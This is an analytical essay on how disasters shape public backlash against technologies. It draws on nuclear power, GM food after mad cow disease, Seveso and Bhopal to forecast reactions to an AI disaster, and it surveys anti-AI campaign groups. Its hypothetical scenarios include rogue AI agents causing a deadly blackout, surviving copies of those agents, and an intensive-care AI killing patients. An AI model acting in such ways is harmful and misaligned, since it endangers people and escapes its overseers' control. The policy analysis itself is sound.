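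Policy may also influence opinion. Between 1978 and 1987, the balance of opinion moved against nuclear power by 70 points in Italy and 52 in Denmark, which had both given up their nuclear plans by the end of the period. It moved slightly in favour in France and Belgium, which built more than they had planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people adjust their views to what seems possible, and stop seeing a problem in something they can't change. That may explain part of the difference, but Chernobyl happened between the two polls, and in Italy opinion probably also helped to produce the decision. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison of Western European countries, argues that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy. France in 2011 is a good example.

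### From reactors to AI

If AI follows the nuclear pattern, opinion will shift most in the places a disaster reaches, and protest will grow fastest where people are already campaigning. In scenario A, the blacked-out regions would correspond to the countries under the heaviest fallout, and local fights over data centers could correspond to the protests at Wackersdorf. A government that wanted calm could quickly postpone a few unpopular projects, as the Dutch did. Opponents would also find it easier to stop planned data centers or larger models than to get AI withdrawn once millions of people use it.

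Shutting down AI would be much harder than shutting down nuclear power, because a model can be copied and moved. Germany could set a closing date in law for each of its seventeen reactors, but once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy. Data centers are the nearest equivalent to reactors, because they are large and need permits and a lot of electricity. But if one country closes its data centers, companies can run the same model for the same customers from another country.

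Governments would also lose an excuse they had in 1986. French and German officials both said, with some justification, that Soviet reactors were unlike their own. According to Koopmans and Duyvendak, this argument convinced the public in France but not in Germany. In scenario A, much of the world might be using the model behind the agents that cut the power, or a closely related one. Rival developers would certainly claim that their models were different, but outsiders would find that claim harder to check than the design of a reactor.

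A blackout also ends when power returns, whereas fallout stayed in the soil and people went on worrying about milk and mushrooms. Fear should therefore fade sooner after scenario A, unless investigators couldn't rule out that copies of the agents had survived. Ordinary people couldn't see those copies, just as they couldn't see radiation, and would have to rely on official assurances that the copies were gone.

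## Why Europe rejected genetically modified food after mad cow disease

In Europe in the 1990s, mad cow disease, a disaster in beef farming, helped turn people against genetically modified (GM) crops, which had no part in it and had caused no comparable harm. GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered, often by adding one from another species so that the plant can survive a weedkiller or poison insects. Reactor accidents, by contrast, turned people against reactors themselves. If distrust can spread from one technology to another, as it did to GM crops, a disaster caused by AI agents could also damage AI products that share little with them except the name "AI".

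### From beef to soybeans

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in the British herd in November 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle, which caught it from feed containing the remains of other cattle. James and Marks (2006) describe the government's response in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*. By 1988 there were 1,000 known cases, and the government banned the feed and ordered the slaughter of suspect animals. It paid farmers only half of what each animal was worth, which critics said would encourage them to hide sick cows. Officials kept assuring the public that people could not catch the disease from meat. In 1990, after a cat was found to have the disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. Five years later, the television programme *World in Action* covered the death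 of a 19-year-old from Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disease in humans. The government did not investigate his death and repeated that there was no evidence of a link with BSE.

On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that ten young people had caught a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and that scientists could not rule out infected beef as the cause. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* recounts that he still called the remaining risk from beef "extremely small". Consumption of British beef fell by 40%. The variant eventually killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

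About two weeks after Dorrell's announcement, the European Union (EU) approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive the company's weedkiller. The first shipments arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soy, so shoppers could not tell which processed foods contained it.

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a researcher at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, told the television programme *World in Action* that GM potatoes had damaged the organs of laboratory rats. The institute suspended him, barred him from speaking to reporters for almost four months and eventually forced him to retire. Leading plant scientists criticised his work, although the medical journal *The Lancet* published part of it in 1999. His experiment may well have been poor, but silencing him must have looked like a cover-up to people who remembered the mad cow crisis.

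The British press controversy over GM food peaked over ten days in February 1999, according to Birks (2000), in *GM Foods*. Marks & Spencer banned GM ingredients in March, and Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco followed. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* calls Marks & Spencer the first British supermarket to do so, though the frozen-food chain Iceland had removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998.

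Governments soon followed the shops. The EU had last approved a GM crop for planting in October 1998, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003). In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU never passed a law to stop approvals, but these five countries had enough votes to block them, and the halt lasted until May 2004. Field trials of GM crops fell by 87%. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* quotes Joschka Fischer, then Germany's foreign minister, on European consumers: "It does not matter what research shows; they just do not want it."

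### How distrust could move from beef to crops

Most shoppers cannot test food themselves, so they rely on officials to tell them whether it is safe. Official approval is informative only if the officials would have objected to a dangerous food. Suppose a shopper thinks a new food has a 10% chance of being harmful. If she believes that regulators approve every safe food and only one harmful food in twenty, their approval lowers her estimate to about 0.6%. If BSE has convinced her that they would approve sixteen harmful foods in twenty, their approval lowers it only to about 8%. Her estimate is then roughly fifteen times as high, although she has learned nothing new about the food.

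Contaminated blood also contributed to distrust. In the 1980s patients in several countries caught HIV from it, and courts later convicted some of the officials responsible. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), a survey report by George Gaskell and colleagues, attributes a crisis of confidence in the 1990s to BSE, contaminated blood and other regulatory failures.

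GM food was an obvious next target after mad cow disease because both involved food, any harm from either might take years to appear, and people saw both as industrial interference with nature. In Britain the same agriculture ministry was involved in both, and in 2000 it had to admit that up to 600 farms had unknowingly sown imported rapeseed containing unapproved GM seed.

### How much BSE explains

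The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, has asked people in many countries whether GM food should be encouraged. The percentages below exclude people with no opinion.

| Support for GM food (%) | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
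| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

In the 1996 survey, carried out in the autumn, more than six months after Dorrell's announcement, a small majority of British people with an opinion still supported GM food. Shoppers were also buying it. From February 1996 two supermarkets sold a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes at a lower price than ordinary purée, and it sold well until the Pusztai affair. So if BSE turned Britain against GM food, it took at least two years to do so, and did so only after Pusztai and the newspapers had connected the two.

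The figures on trust also fit the theory only partly. James and Marks found that 40% of British respondents had confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology in 1996, 34% in 1999 and 50% in 2002. Psychologists had expected a much slower recovery, because trust is supposed to be easier to destroy than to rebuild. By 2002 trust was well above its 1996 level, but support for GM food was still below its own 1996 level, and three years later it had fallen to 35%. Something other than distrust must have been keeping support down. The series begins after the BSE announcement, so we can't tell from it how much trust BSE had already destroyed.

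Comparing countries weakens the BSE explanation further. Britain, Ireland and Portugal were among the countries with the most infected cattle, yet in 2010 they had the highest support for GM food of the fifteen older EU members. In Greece support fell by 28 points between 1996 and 1999, more than anywhere else, although Greece had not yet reported a case of BSE. Greeks could, however, follow the British scandal on television. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, finds that disputes over GM food broke out in several countries almost at the same time. That timing fits a shared cause like BSE, but it also fits the soy shipments, which reached the whole continent at once.

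Trade interests are a rival explanation. In a paper reported by Just Food, Lynch and Vogel point out that the main companies behind GM food were American and Swiss. In 1996–97 the EU had about 485 biotechnology companies with 39,000 employees, while the United States had some 1,300 with 153,000. European governments therefore had less to lose by blocking approvals. But trade interests can't explain why shoppers objected, and many governments, including Britain's, wanted the technology to succeed. Lynch and Vogel themselves also argue that BSE opened a "political window" for opponents.

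Farm politics probably mattered as well. *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* summarises the view that GM crops helped global agribusiness at the expense of Europe's smaller family farms. Europe also had little need for higher yields, because it already produced more of some foods than it could sell. European resistance to biotechnology on farms began well before the crisis of 1996. The EU had kept a hormone that raises cows' milk yield, made using genetically modified bacteria, off the market since 1990. It banned the hormone permanently at the end of the decade, citing the health of cows rather than people.

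In some countries opposition began earlier. Denmark passed a law on gene technology in 1986, and Germany in 1990. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and crops. Neither Austria nor Denmark had much BSE, and support for GM food there was almost the same in 2010 as in 1996. The German case is less clear, because support was near the European average in 1996 and later halved.

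BSE therefore seems to have contributed to the rejection of GM food more in some places than in others. It ruined the credibility of official assurances just before the promoters of GM food needed them. Austria and Denmark would almost certainly have resisted GM food anyway. In Britain, the scandal may have turned a disputed experiment on rats into a national crisis, though we can't know what would have happened in 1998 without BSE.

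### Why the whole category suffered

Many Europeans rejected GM food altogether, rather than responding to their distrust of officials by demanding better tests for each product, partly because they couldn't see what GM food was for. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) ran group discussions in ten countries, where people asked why anyone would alter food that was already good and plentiful. They then used a Eurobarometer survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries to test whether the lack of benefits mattered more than the risks.

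| What people saw in GM food | Share of sample | Their view |
|---|---|---|
| Risk but no benefit | 62% | 83% opposed |
| Both risk and benefit | 18% | 52% in favour |
| Benefit but no risk | 14% | 81% in favour |
| Neither | 6% | Left out of the analysis |

Support among people who saw both a risk and a benefit was at least 35 points higher than among those who saw only a risk, and 29 points lower than among those who saw only a benefit. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that many people first ask whether a product is useful and reject it if it isn't, however small the risk. If so, telling them that GM food is safe would change little.

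However, research on the affect heuristic found that people who already dislike a technology tend to deny that it has benefits, so some of the 62% may have rejected GM food first and called it useless afterwards. The same research group also got a different result in 2010, when perceived safety predicted support far better than perceived benefit did. But that survey asked whether GM food was safe for respondents and their families, a more personal question than the earlier one about future generations.

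The 2010 survey tested this more directly by asking about apples that needed less pesticide. Only 27% of people with an opinion supported GM food in general. When interviewers described an apple with a disease-resistance gene from another species, support was 33%, so mentioning a benefit apparently helped a little. When the gene came from a wild apple, support rose to 55%, although the benefit was the same. People seem to have cared more about how natural the apple seemed than about the benefit.

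From 1998, EU law required labels on foods with detectable modified soy or maize, which let dissatisfied shoppers avoid them. Supermarkets had to either print "genetically modified" on hundreds of products or change the recipes. The modified soy saved money mainly for farmers, so shops gained almost nothing by keeping it. If 5% of a chain's customers would go elsewhere to avoid GM ingredients and no one would switch shops to find them, the chain would lose by stocking them even if the other 95% didn't care. Once one large chain had made being GM-free a selling point, the rest had good reason to copy it, so a minority of shoppers could effectively decide what everyone ate. The tomato purée also disappeared from the shelves, even though it was cheap and popular.

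Friends of the Earth put pressure on supermarkets, which were a good target because they could act within weeks, while governments would have taken years. Campaigners argued that GM food was unnatural, insufficiently tested and profitable mainly for foreign companies, a message that applied equally to soy, maize and tomatoes.

The rejection was less complete where shoppers saw no label. Europe continued to import large amounts of modified soy as animal feed, because meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate it did not have to be labelled.

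Medicines largely escaped the backlash. Diabetics had been using insulin from modified bacteria since the 1980s, with hardly any public objection. *Biotechnology and the European public* found that opposition to GM food was widespread at the end of the 1990s, while attitudes to medical uses remained positive. In 2010, 64% of Europeans approved of gene therapy, though most of them only under strict laws. A patient can see what a medicine is for and may suffer without it. A doctor usually recommends it, and according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, Europeans had high trust in doctors on this subject but comparatively little in national governments or the biotechnology industry.

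### The American exception

Americans ate the same crops without comparable protest. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by about 2001 over half of the American soybean crop and over 70% of the cotton crop were grown from modified seed. Lynch and Vogel estimated that about 60% of food in American shops contained biotechnology products by the end of 1999, and saw little evidence of a broad backlash.

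Americans did have some doubts. Raeburn (2013) writes that they grew more concerned, and began to react more like Europeans, after a letter in *Nature* in May 1999 suggested that pollen from modified maize could harm monarch butterflies. Later field studies did not confirm the danger. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* summarises surveys by Lusk and Rozan, which found that 77% of Americans accepted moving a gene within the same kind of plant, compared with 38% of the French. The surveys also found that people in both countries rejected transfers from outside the plant world.

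The United States had no BSE scandal in the 1990s, and the federal government did not require labels on GM food until 2022. Worried Americans could buy organic food but could not easily tell which ordinary products to avoid, so supermarkets had little to compete over. The United States and Europe differed in trust, labels and retail competition, so comparing them doesn't show which of these mattered most.

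### How Europe's rules changed afterwards

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt on GM approvals at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay in approving GM products and that bans by six member countries lacked proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. The EU had already resumed approvals, and winning the case did little for growers. In 2009 farmers in the EU planted about 95,000 hectares of GM crops, less than 0.1 percent of the world total. Six countries still had bans in 2010.

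The EU has since relaxed its position on newer methods. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants, in which scientists change existing genes at chosen points, fell under the old GM rules. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to loosen those rules, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials verify them. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that plants with more complex changes, and those altered to tolerate weedkillers or kill insects, will stay under the GM rules. The law took effect on July 16 but will apply only from July 2028, according to the European Commission. That will be almost thirty years after the last planting approval before the halt.

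Seed bags for the lightly edited plants will need a label, but food made from them won't, which critics in the organic sector resent. Shoppers will therefore lack the labels that made GM food so easy to avoid in 1999. Public opinion may also have softened. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports that 66% of people in the EU worried about GM ingredients in 2010 and 27% in 2019, although changes in how the question was asked may explain some of the fall.

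AI products resemble GM food if customers see little benefit in them and can easily avoid them. Examples are AI-written articles, AI artwork in advertisements, chatbots that replace telephone staff and unrequested assistants on phones. After a disaster, a publisher or shop could advertise itself as free of AI and lose hardly any customers. Software that finds tumours in scans or helps to design drugs is more like genetically modified medicine. So, to a lesser degree, are coding assistants, which their users value and would find hard to give up. AI that checks bank payments for fraud is closer to the genetically modified soy in animal feed, since customers never see it. If officials had called the agents in scenario A safe before the blackout, people would have reason to doubt official assurances about all these products. They would probably start by avoiding the ones labelled as AI.

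## Disasters that did not turn the public against a technology

Accidents at chemical plants have killed thousands of people, yet hardly anyone gave up chemicals as a result. GM food, by contrast, met a backlash without having caused any comparable disaster. A forecaster who studied only nuclear reactors and GM crops would miss cases like the chemical industry.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that activists have used to argue for restricting a technology, along with the harm each one did and the policies that followed. The amount of harm had little relation to the policy response. The accident at Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure but reinforced stricter regulation, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody but is listed among the causes of Europe's turn against GM food. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 10 million gallons of oil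 off Alaska, and Congress responded by phasing in double hulls for tankers, but Americans went on using oil. The list probably leans towards famous cases, since it would leave out any disaster that no activist managed to use.

### Seveso

On July 10, 1976, an explosion at the ICMESA chemical plant north of Milan released a cloud containing dioxin, then considered one of the most toxic substances ever made. The cloud settled on an area about six kilometres long and one kilometre wide, including part of the town of Seveso. De Marchi, Funtowicz and Ravetz report in *Seveso* that neither residents nor local officials had suspected that the plant was dangerous. In thirty years, the plant had drawn only occasional complaints about the smell. By the parent company's account, managers knew about the dioxin within four days, but the company took ten days to confirm it. By then, animals were dying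 and children were in hospital with skin lesions. The authorities eventually evacuated more than 700 people.

The gas killed nobody at the time. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that about 37,000 residents were exposed, 736 of them in the most contaminated zone. About 200 children developed chloracne, a skin disease that dioxin causes. The long-term toll is less certain. *Cancer incidence in the population exposed to dioxin after the "Seveso accident"* (Pesatori, Consonni and colleagues, 2009) found no more cancer overall than expected in any zone over twenty years. *TCDD and cancer* reports four deaths from multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in the worst zone, where one would have been expected. *Dioxin Revisited*, however, reports that 166 men in the two most contaminated zones died of cancer in twenty years, about 10% more than expected. That would mean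 some 15 extra deaths, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from none to almost 40.

People near the plant were terrified all the same. Dioxin was invisible, like radiation, and had contaminated Agent Orange, the chemical that American forces sprayed on Vietnamese forests. Pregnant women feared birth defects, and customers elsewhere rejected goods from the area. Evacuated residents twice reoccupied their homes, and in 1980 terrorists murdered the plant's production director. People in Seveso were angry as well as afraid, but they directed their anger at the company and the regional government. The company promised within about a month to pay for the damage, most private claimants had settled by 1978, and the site is now a park. Compensation and a clear culprit probably helped the town recover, though De Marchi and colleagues point out that part of the recovery involved sending contaminated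 waste abroad.

In June 1982 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted what became known as the Seveso Directive, although residents complained that the name insulted them. It required manufacturers to identify what could go wrong, take precautions and notify the authorities, who had to prepare emergency plans for the surrounding area. For the first time in Europe, people living near a dangerous plant had to be given safety information, as well as those working in it, a requirement that met strong resistance. Governments had already begun urgent talks on common rules after a British chemical plant exploded at Flixborough in 1974, so the Seveso disaster sped up a law that might have come anyway. Trade concerns also helped, because common rules stopped companies in countries with lax rules from undercutting the rest.

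### Bhopal

The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 was far deadlier, but nobody knows by how much. ARIA (2014), a French government file on the accident, gives the official toll and the range in other sources. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster* lists the competing counts, including the charity's own.

| Estimate of deaths at Bhopal | Period | Given by |
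|---|---|---|
| 3,787 | Total | Madhya Pradesh state government (ARIA) |
| 8,000–10,000 | First three days | Bhopal Medical Appeal |
| Up to 10,000 | First few days | Highest estimate cited by Broughton |
| 15,000–20,000 | The following two decades | Reports cited by Broughton |
| 5,000–25,000 | Total | Other sources (ARIA) |

The official number of people poisoned is over 500,000, and other estimates of the injured range from 200,000 to 800,000. According to Shrivastava, in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis*, the estimates vary partly because families buried or cremated many of the dead before anyone registered them. Nearly 400,000 people also fled Bhopal, and some never returned for researchers to examine. Amnesty International (2024) cites a 2018 study that found death rates were still 28% higher among people exposed to the gas.

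Another 200,000 people fled two weeks after the leak, when the government began neutralising the gas left in the plant. Environmental activism grew across India, and Broughton describes how residents of Goa fought a planned nylon plant for nearly a decade until the American company DuPont abandoned the site. Although Indians were willing to oppose factories, farmers kept using pesticides, and the toxic pesticide endosulfan stayed in use in the state of Kerala for another 15 years. India passed a general environmental protection law in 1986, but in Broughton's view governments then put economic growth ahead of enforcing it.

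In the United States, Union Carbide made the gas that leaked at Bhopal at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. The plant's later owner did not stop making it until 2011, after a long local campaign. Congress responded to Bhopal in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they store and to report their toxic releases publicly, but does not ban any chemicals. European governments tightened the Seveso Directive in 1987 and 1988, after Bhopal and accidents in Mexico City and Basel. They lowered the amounts of some chemicals that a site could hold before the rules applied, and required companies and officials to publish safety information without being asked. According to De Marchi and colleagues, the European principle on informing the public remained weaker than the American one because officials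 decided what people needed to know.

### Why governments regulated plants instead of banning chemicals

Governments do sometimes ban chemicals. In 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. These were a single family of chemicals, the products themselves caused the damage, and manufacturers had substitutes nearly ready. There was no comparable product to ban after Seveso or Bhopal. Chemicals as a whole include medicines, paint and fertiliser, and no voter could seriously want to ban them all.

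People could also blame both accidents on how the companies ran their plants. After an earlier accident with the process used at ICMESA, the American company Dow had enclosed its new reactor in a second vessel to catch leaks. De Marchi and colleagues think a similar vessel would probably have prevented the Seveso disaster. At Bhopal, four safety devices failed on the same night, so it was natural to demand devices that worked. Even people who thought the chemical itself was too dangerous could ask for its removal from one plant without rejecting pesticides in general.

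The third reason is that governments wanted the products. Mathur and Morehouse recount in *Twice Poisoned Bhopal* that India's government had encouraged Union Carbide to build the plant during the Green Revolution, a drive for higher harvests that relied on new seeds, fertilisers and pesticides. The local authorities knew about safety problems before the leak but feared losing a large employer. The people who suffered most were poor and lived next to the plant, while farmers and shoppers all over the country benefited.

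Nuclear power was easier to reject than chemicals because voters who feared reactors could get the same electricity from coal or gas. AI is more like chemicals. It has thousands of uses, and many people would blame a disaster on one company's failure to control its system. A law that makes AI companies report dangerous tests and prepare for escapes would follow the pattern of the Seveso Directive. A ban would be more likely if people saw a particular kind of AI, such as autonomous agents, as the source of the danger and thought they could replace it.

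### Colonial Pipeline and COVID-19

In May 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down its own fuel pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol, some hoarded it, prices jumped and the White House intervened. Few cyberattacks have disrupted life for so many Americans. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom. Officials then ordered pipeline operators to report attacks and put someone in charge of cybersecurity, and President Biden told Vladimir Putin that such infrastructure should be off limits to hackers in Russia. Hardly anyone proposed disconnecting pipelines from computers. The earlier attacks on Ukraine's grid were technically more impressive, but few people outside the security profession remember them, probably because power returned within hours. A week-long blackout like the one in scenario A would be much harder to forget.

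COVID-19 was a disaster on another scale, but it led to only limited protection against the next pandemic. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted it in 2025. It covers the sharing of pathogens and medical supplies, but nobody can enforce it directly, the United States is not taking part, and the negotiators left difficult questions about pathogen-sharing open. Governments also neglected cheaper measures, such as filtering the air in public buildings and planning vaccine distribution in advance. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that banning the riskiest virus research would have affected very few scientists, and suggests that COVID-19 may have made a ban harder by turning the subject into a political quarrel.

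Much of the public's anger during the pandemic was about lockdowns, masks and vaccine mandates, which affected people's daily lives. Prevention did not mobilize as many people, because nobody can point to a pandemic that was prevented. Similarly, if officials had to cut off cloud services for weeks after an AI disaster to be sure that rogue agents were gone, many people might be angrier about the shutdown than about the agents.

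### Eight conditions for a warning shot

The August 2026 LessWrong analysis of warning shots sets out what an event would need to lead to effective restraints on AI. Supporters of an immediate halt to frontier general AI development wrote it to persuade people not to wait for a disaster. That gives them a reason to emphasise the obstacles, though the obstacles are real. The ratings below are judgements about the three scenarios and assume that nothing else in the world has changed.

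| Condition | Meaning | A: deadly blackout | B: suspected AI pandemic | C: data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible on what we know now | Uncertain | Uncertain | Pass |
| Timely | Early enough for prevention to work | Uncertain | Uncertain | Pass |
| Visceral | Makes a strong impression | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Sudden | People experience it as one moment | Pass | Pass | Uncertain |
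| Unexpected | Makes people rethink what they believed | Pass | Pass | Uncertain |
| Attributed | People see AI as a cause | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Backlash | Turns people against further AI development | Uncertain | Fail | Fail |
| Response available | A suitable policy and its advocates are ready | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Scenario B has the most deaths, but people would not connect them to AI. Even if they did suspect AI, they would probably see it helping to design vaccines at the same time. A severe pandemic might also keep governments too busy to regulate AI companies while the companies carried on working. Something much like Scenario C has already happened, and it did not cause a backlash because it disrupted nobody's life. Scenario A is the most likely of the three to cause one, but people would ask for stricter tests and better-guarded power stations rather than an international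 halt, because those would be ready sooner and look easier. According to the analysis, a government may need to try the easy policies and see them fail before it considers a harder one.

The list has two faults as a forecasting tool. First, requiring all eight conditions makes success look rare almost by construction. An event with an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition would meet all eight only 17% of the time. But the conditions aren't independent, and history suggests that an event doesn't need to meet all of them. Mad cow disease contributed to a backlash against GM crops, even though nobody blamed GM crops for the disease. Second, one of the conditions, "backlash", is part of what a forecaster is trying to predict. Bhopal was visceral, sudden, unexpected and plainly caused by a chemical plant, but it produced no general hostility to chemicals. Saying that it failed the backlash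 condition only restates that outcome and doesn't explain it.

### Where the anger could go instead

A foreign enemy would be the easiest target to blame instead of AI, and politicians who wanted to slow AI down during a conflict would risk sounding as if they wanted to disarm. Scenario A involves no enemy state, but officials might well suspect one in the first days, and some people would keep blaming one after investigators had ruled it out.

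Fear can also increase demand for AI. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used its model for hacking, it argued that the same abilities made the model crucial for defence. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a bolder version of this argument in a hypothetical case. A terrorist tricks a model into helping him, and the companies conclude that the model was too stupid to notice, so the next one must be smarter. Such arguments are hard to resist because they will often be partly true. They would become less convincing if the attacks kept succeeding, because people would eventually doubt that AI could stop them.

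Harm that grows slowly may never provoke much anger. Broughton cites a report that pesticide poisoning kills at least 22,000 people a year in India, nearly six times the official death toll at Bhopal, but receives far less attention. Military robots are also spreading gradually without much public anger. When Ukrainian forces captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, the news was treated mainly as a matter for defence specialists. If AI agents caused a slightly worse breach every few months, each would seem normal compared with the last, and by 2028 the public might accept breaches that would have horrified it in 2025.

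### Whether people have to be ready

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster teaches people little unless they already hold a view that it confirms, quickly recognise what it means and know what to do next. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. She concludes that the effect of a warning shot will be proportional to the work campaigners have done beforehand. Her organisation does such work, so she has a stake in that conclusion, but the hospital scenario is believable, especially for harm that appears in many places at once.

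Three Mile Island is the obvious objection to Elmore's argument, because opposition to new reactors rose by about half without the public first spending years learning reactor physics. Elmore could answer that Americans already associated radiation with bombs and cancer, and that some had just watched a film about a meltdown. Seveso's residents had no opinion of the plant before July 1976, but they had heard of Agent Orange, and they were frightened within days of hearing the word "dioxin". So people do seem to need some existing idea that helps them interpret the event, but it can be crude and needn't come from campaigners.

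Most people already have such an idea about AI. For decades, films have shown machines turning on their makers, and most Americans are at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. In scenario A, they would quickly understand what had happened. Elmore's last condition is the hardest to meet. A frightened person in 1979 could demand that the government stop licensing reactors, but far fewer people today could name the equivalent demand for AI.

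## The anti-AI groups that already exist

A disaster can anger millions of people in a day, but training organizers, raising money, finding lawyers and agreeing on a demand take much longer. Groups that have done this work beforehand can recruit people while they are still angry. Such groups already exist around AI, though most are small and many don't oppose AI as such, so "anti-AI" is a loose label.

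### Why anger is not enough

In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that anger explains little about when people protest, because almost every society has enough of it for a movement. Members, money, skills and contacts are scarcer. Their argument helps explain why only a few hundred people march to slow AI down even though most Americans want it slowed. Worried people would also benefit from a slowdown whether or not they marched, so they may be tempted to leave the marching to others.

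Edward Walsh's 1981 study of the communities around Three Mile Island qualified this view. He argued that an accident can create a "suddenly imposed grievance" that moves people who had shown no interest in protest. In Middletown, next to the plant, residents founded People Against Nuclear Energy after the accident. Downstream in Lancaster, the new Susquehanna Valley Alliance fought plans to release contaminated water into the river. But Three Mile Island Alert had formed in Harrisburg two years before the accident, so newcomers had experienced activists nearby.

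Even there, Walsh and Rex Warland later found that most residents who opposed restarting the plant's undamaged reactor gave neither time nor money to the groups fighting it. The active minority had a clear demand, to keep that reactor shut. It stayed shut until October 1985, though the regulator's own proceedings also took up much of that time.

Data centers already create grievances like this on a small scale. *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers* (Kubersky, 2026) describes Elizabeth Bauer, a community activist in Frederick County, Maryland, who had accepted a large Amazon data center before it expanded by about 1,000 acres beyond the original plans.

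### Who is campaigning

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It has groups in 17 countries, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished. Its members march, hand out leaflets and lobby politicians, but PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience. StopAI allows it and wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. UnHerd (2026) reports that StopAI co-founder Guido Reichstadter went 30 days on only vitamins and electrolytes to protest against Anthropic.

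Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, leads Stop the AI Race. The group's single demand is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if all the others credibly do the same (Financial Express, 2026). This condition addresses the companies' usual objection that whoever stops alone falls behind. But it also makes the promise easy to make, since a chief executive can agree and never have to pause if rivals don't do the same.

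Pull the Plug began in Britain around the start of 2026. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group wants citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people advised by experts, to make binding decisions about AI. Pull the Plug's *About Us* says its members are not "anti-AI" but object to control by a few American companies.

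ControlAI, also based in Britain, mainly lobbies politicians. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British Parliament had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. After a disaster, that support could matter more than large protests, because a sympathetic legislator can introduce a bill the next week.

Local groups opposing data centers are far more numerous. Data Center Watch, a research firm, counted 396 active groups in the United States at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and 833 across 49 states by the end of March 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in that quarter. The firm sells its detailed findings, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Some of the added groups may also have existed before they took up the issue, since the firm says that statewide organizations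 and campaigners on energy, water and land use have joined in. In Scotland, the supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity about a century old, grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centers.

Unlike most of these campaigns, unions have dues-paying members who already know how to act together. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that limited how studios could use AI. Artists have fewer ways to stop work together, and many have turned to lawsuits over copying instead. Religious and conservative critics have congregations and audiences. Two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump in 2025 to urge caution about AI. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed that year's call to prohibit superintelligence.

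| Campaigners | Main demand | Size or reach | Usual tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Pause frontier AI | Groups in 17 countries | Lawful marches, leaflets, lobbying |
| StopAI | Ban human-level AI for good | Small core in San Francisco | Blockades, civil disobedience |
| Stop the AI Race | Companies pause together | About 400 at its largest march | Marches on AI companies |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies | About 300 members | Marches, disrupting events |
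| ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence | Over 100 British parliamentarians | Lobbying |
| Data-center opponents | Stop or change local projects | 833 American groups | Hearings, petitions |
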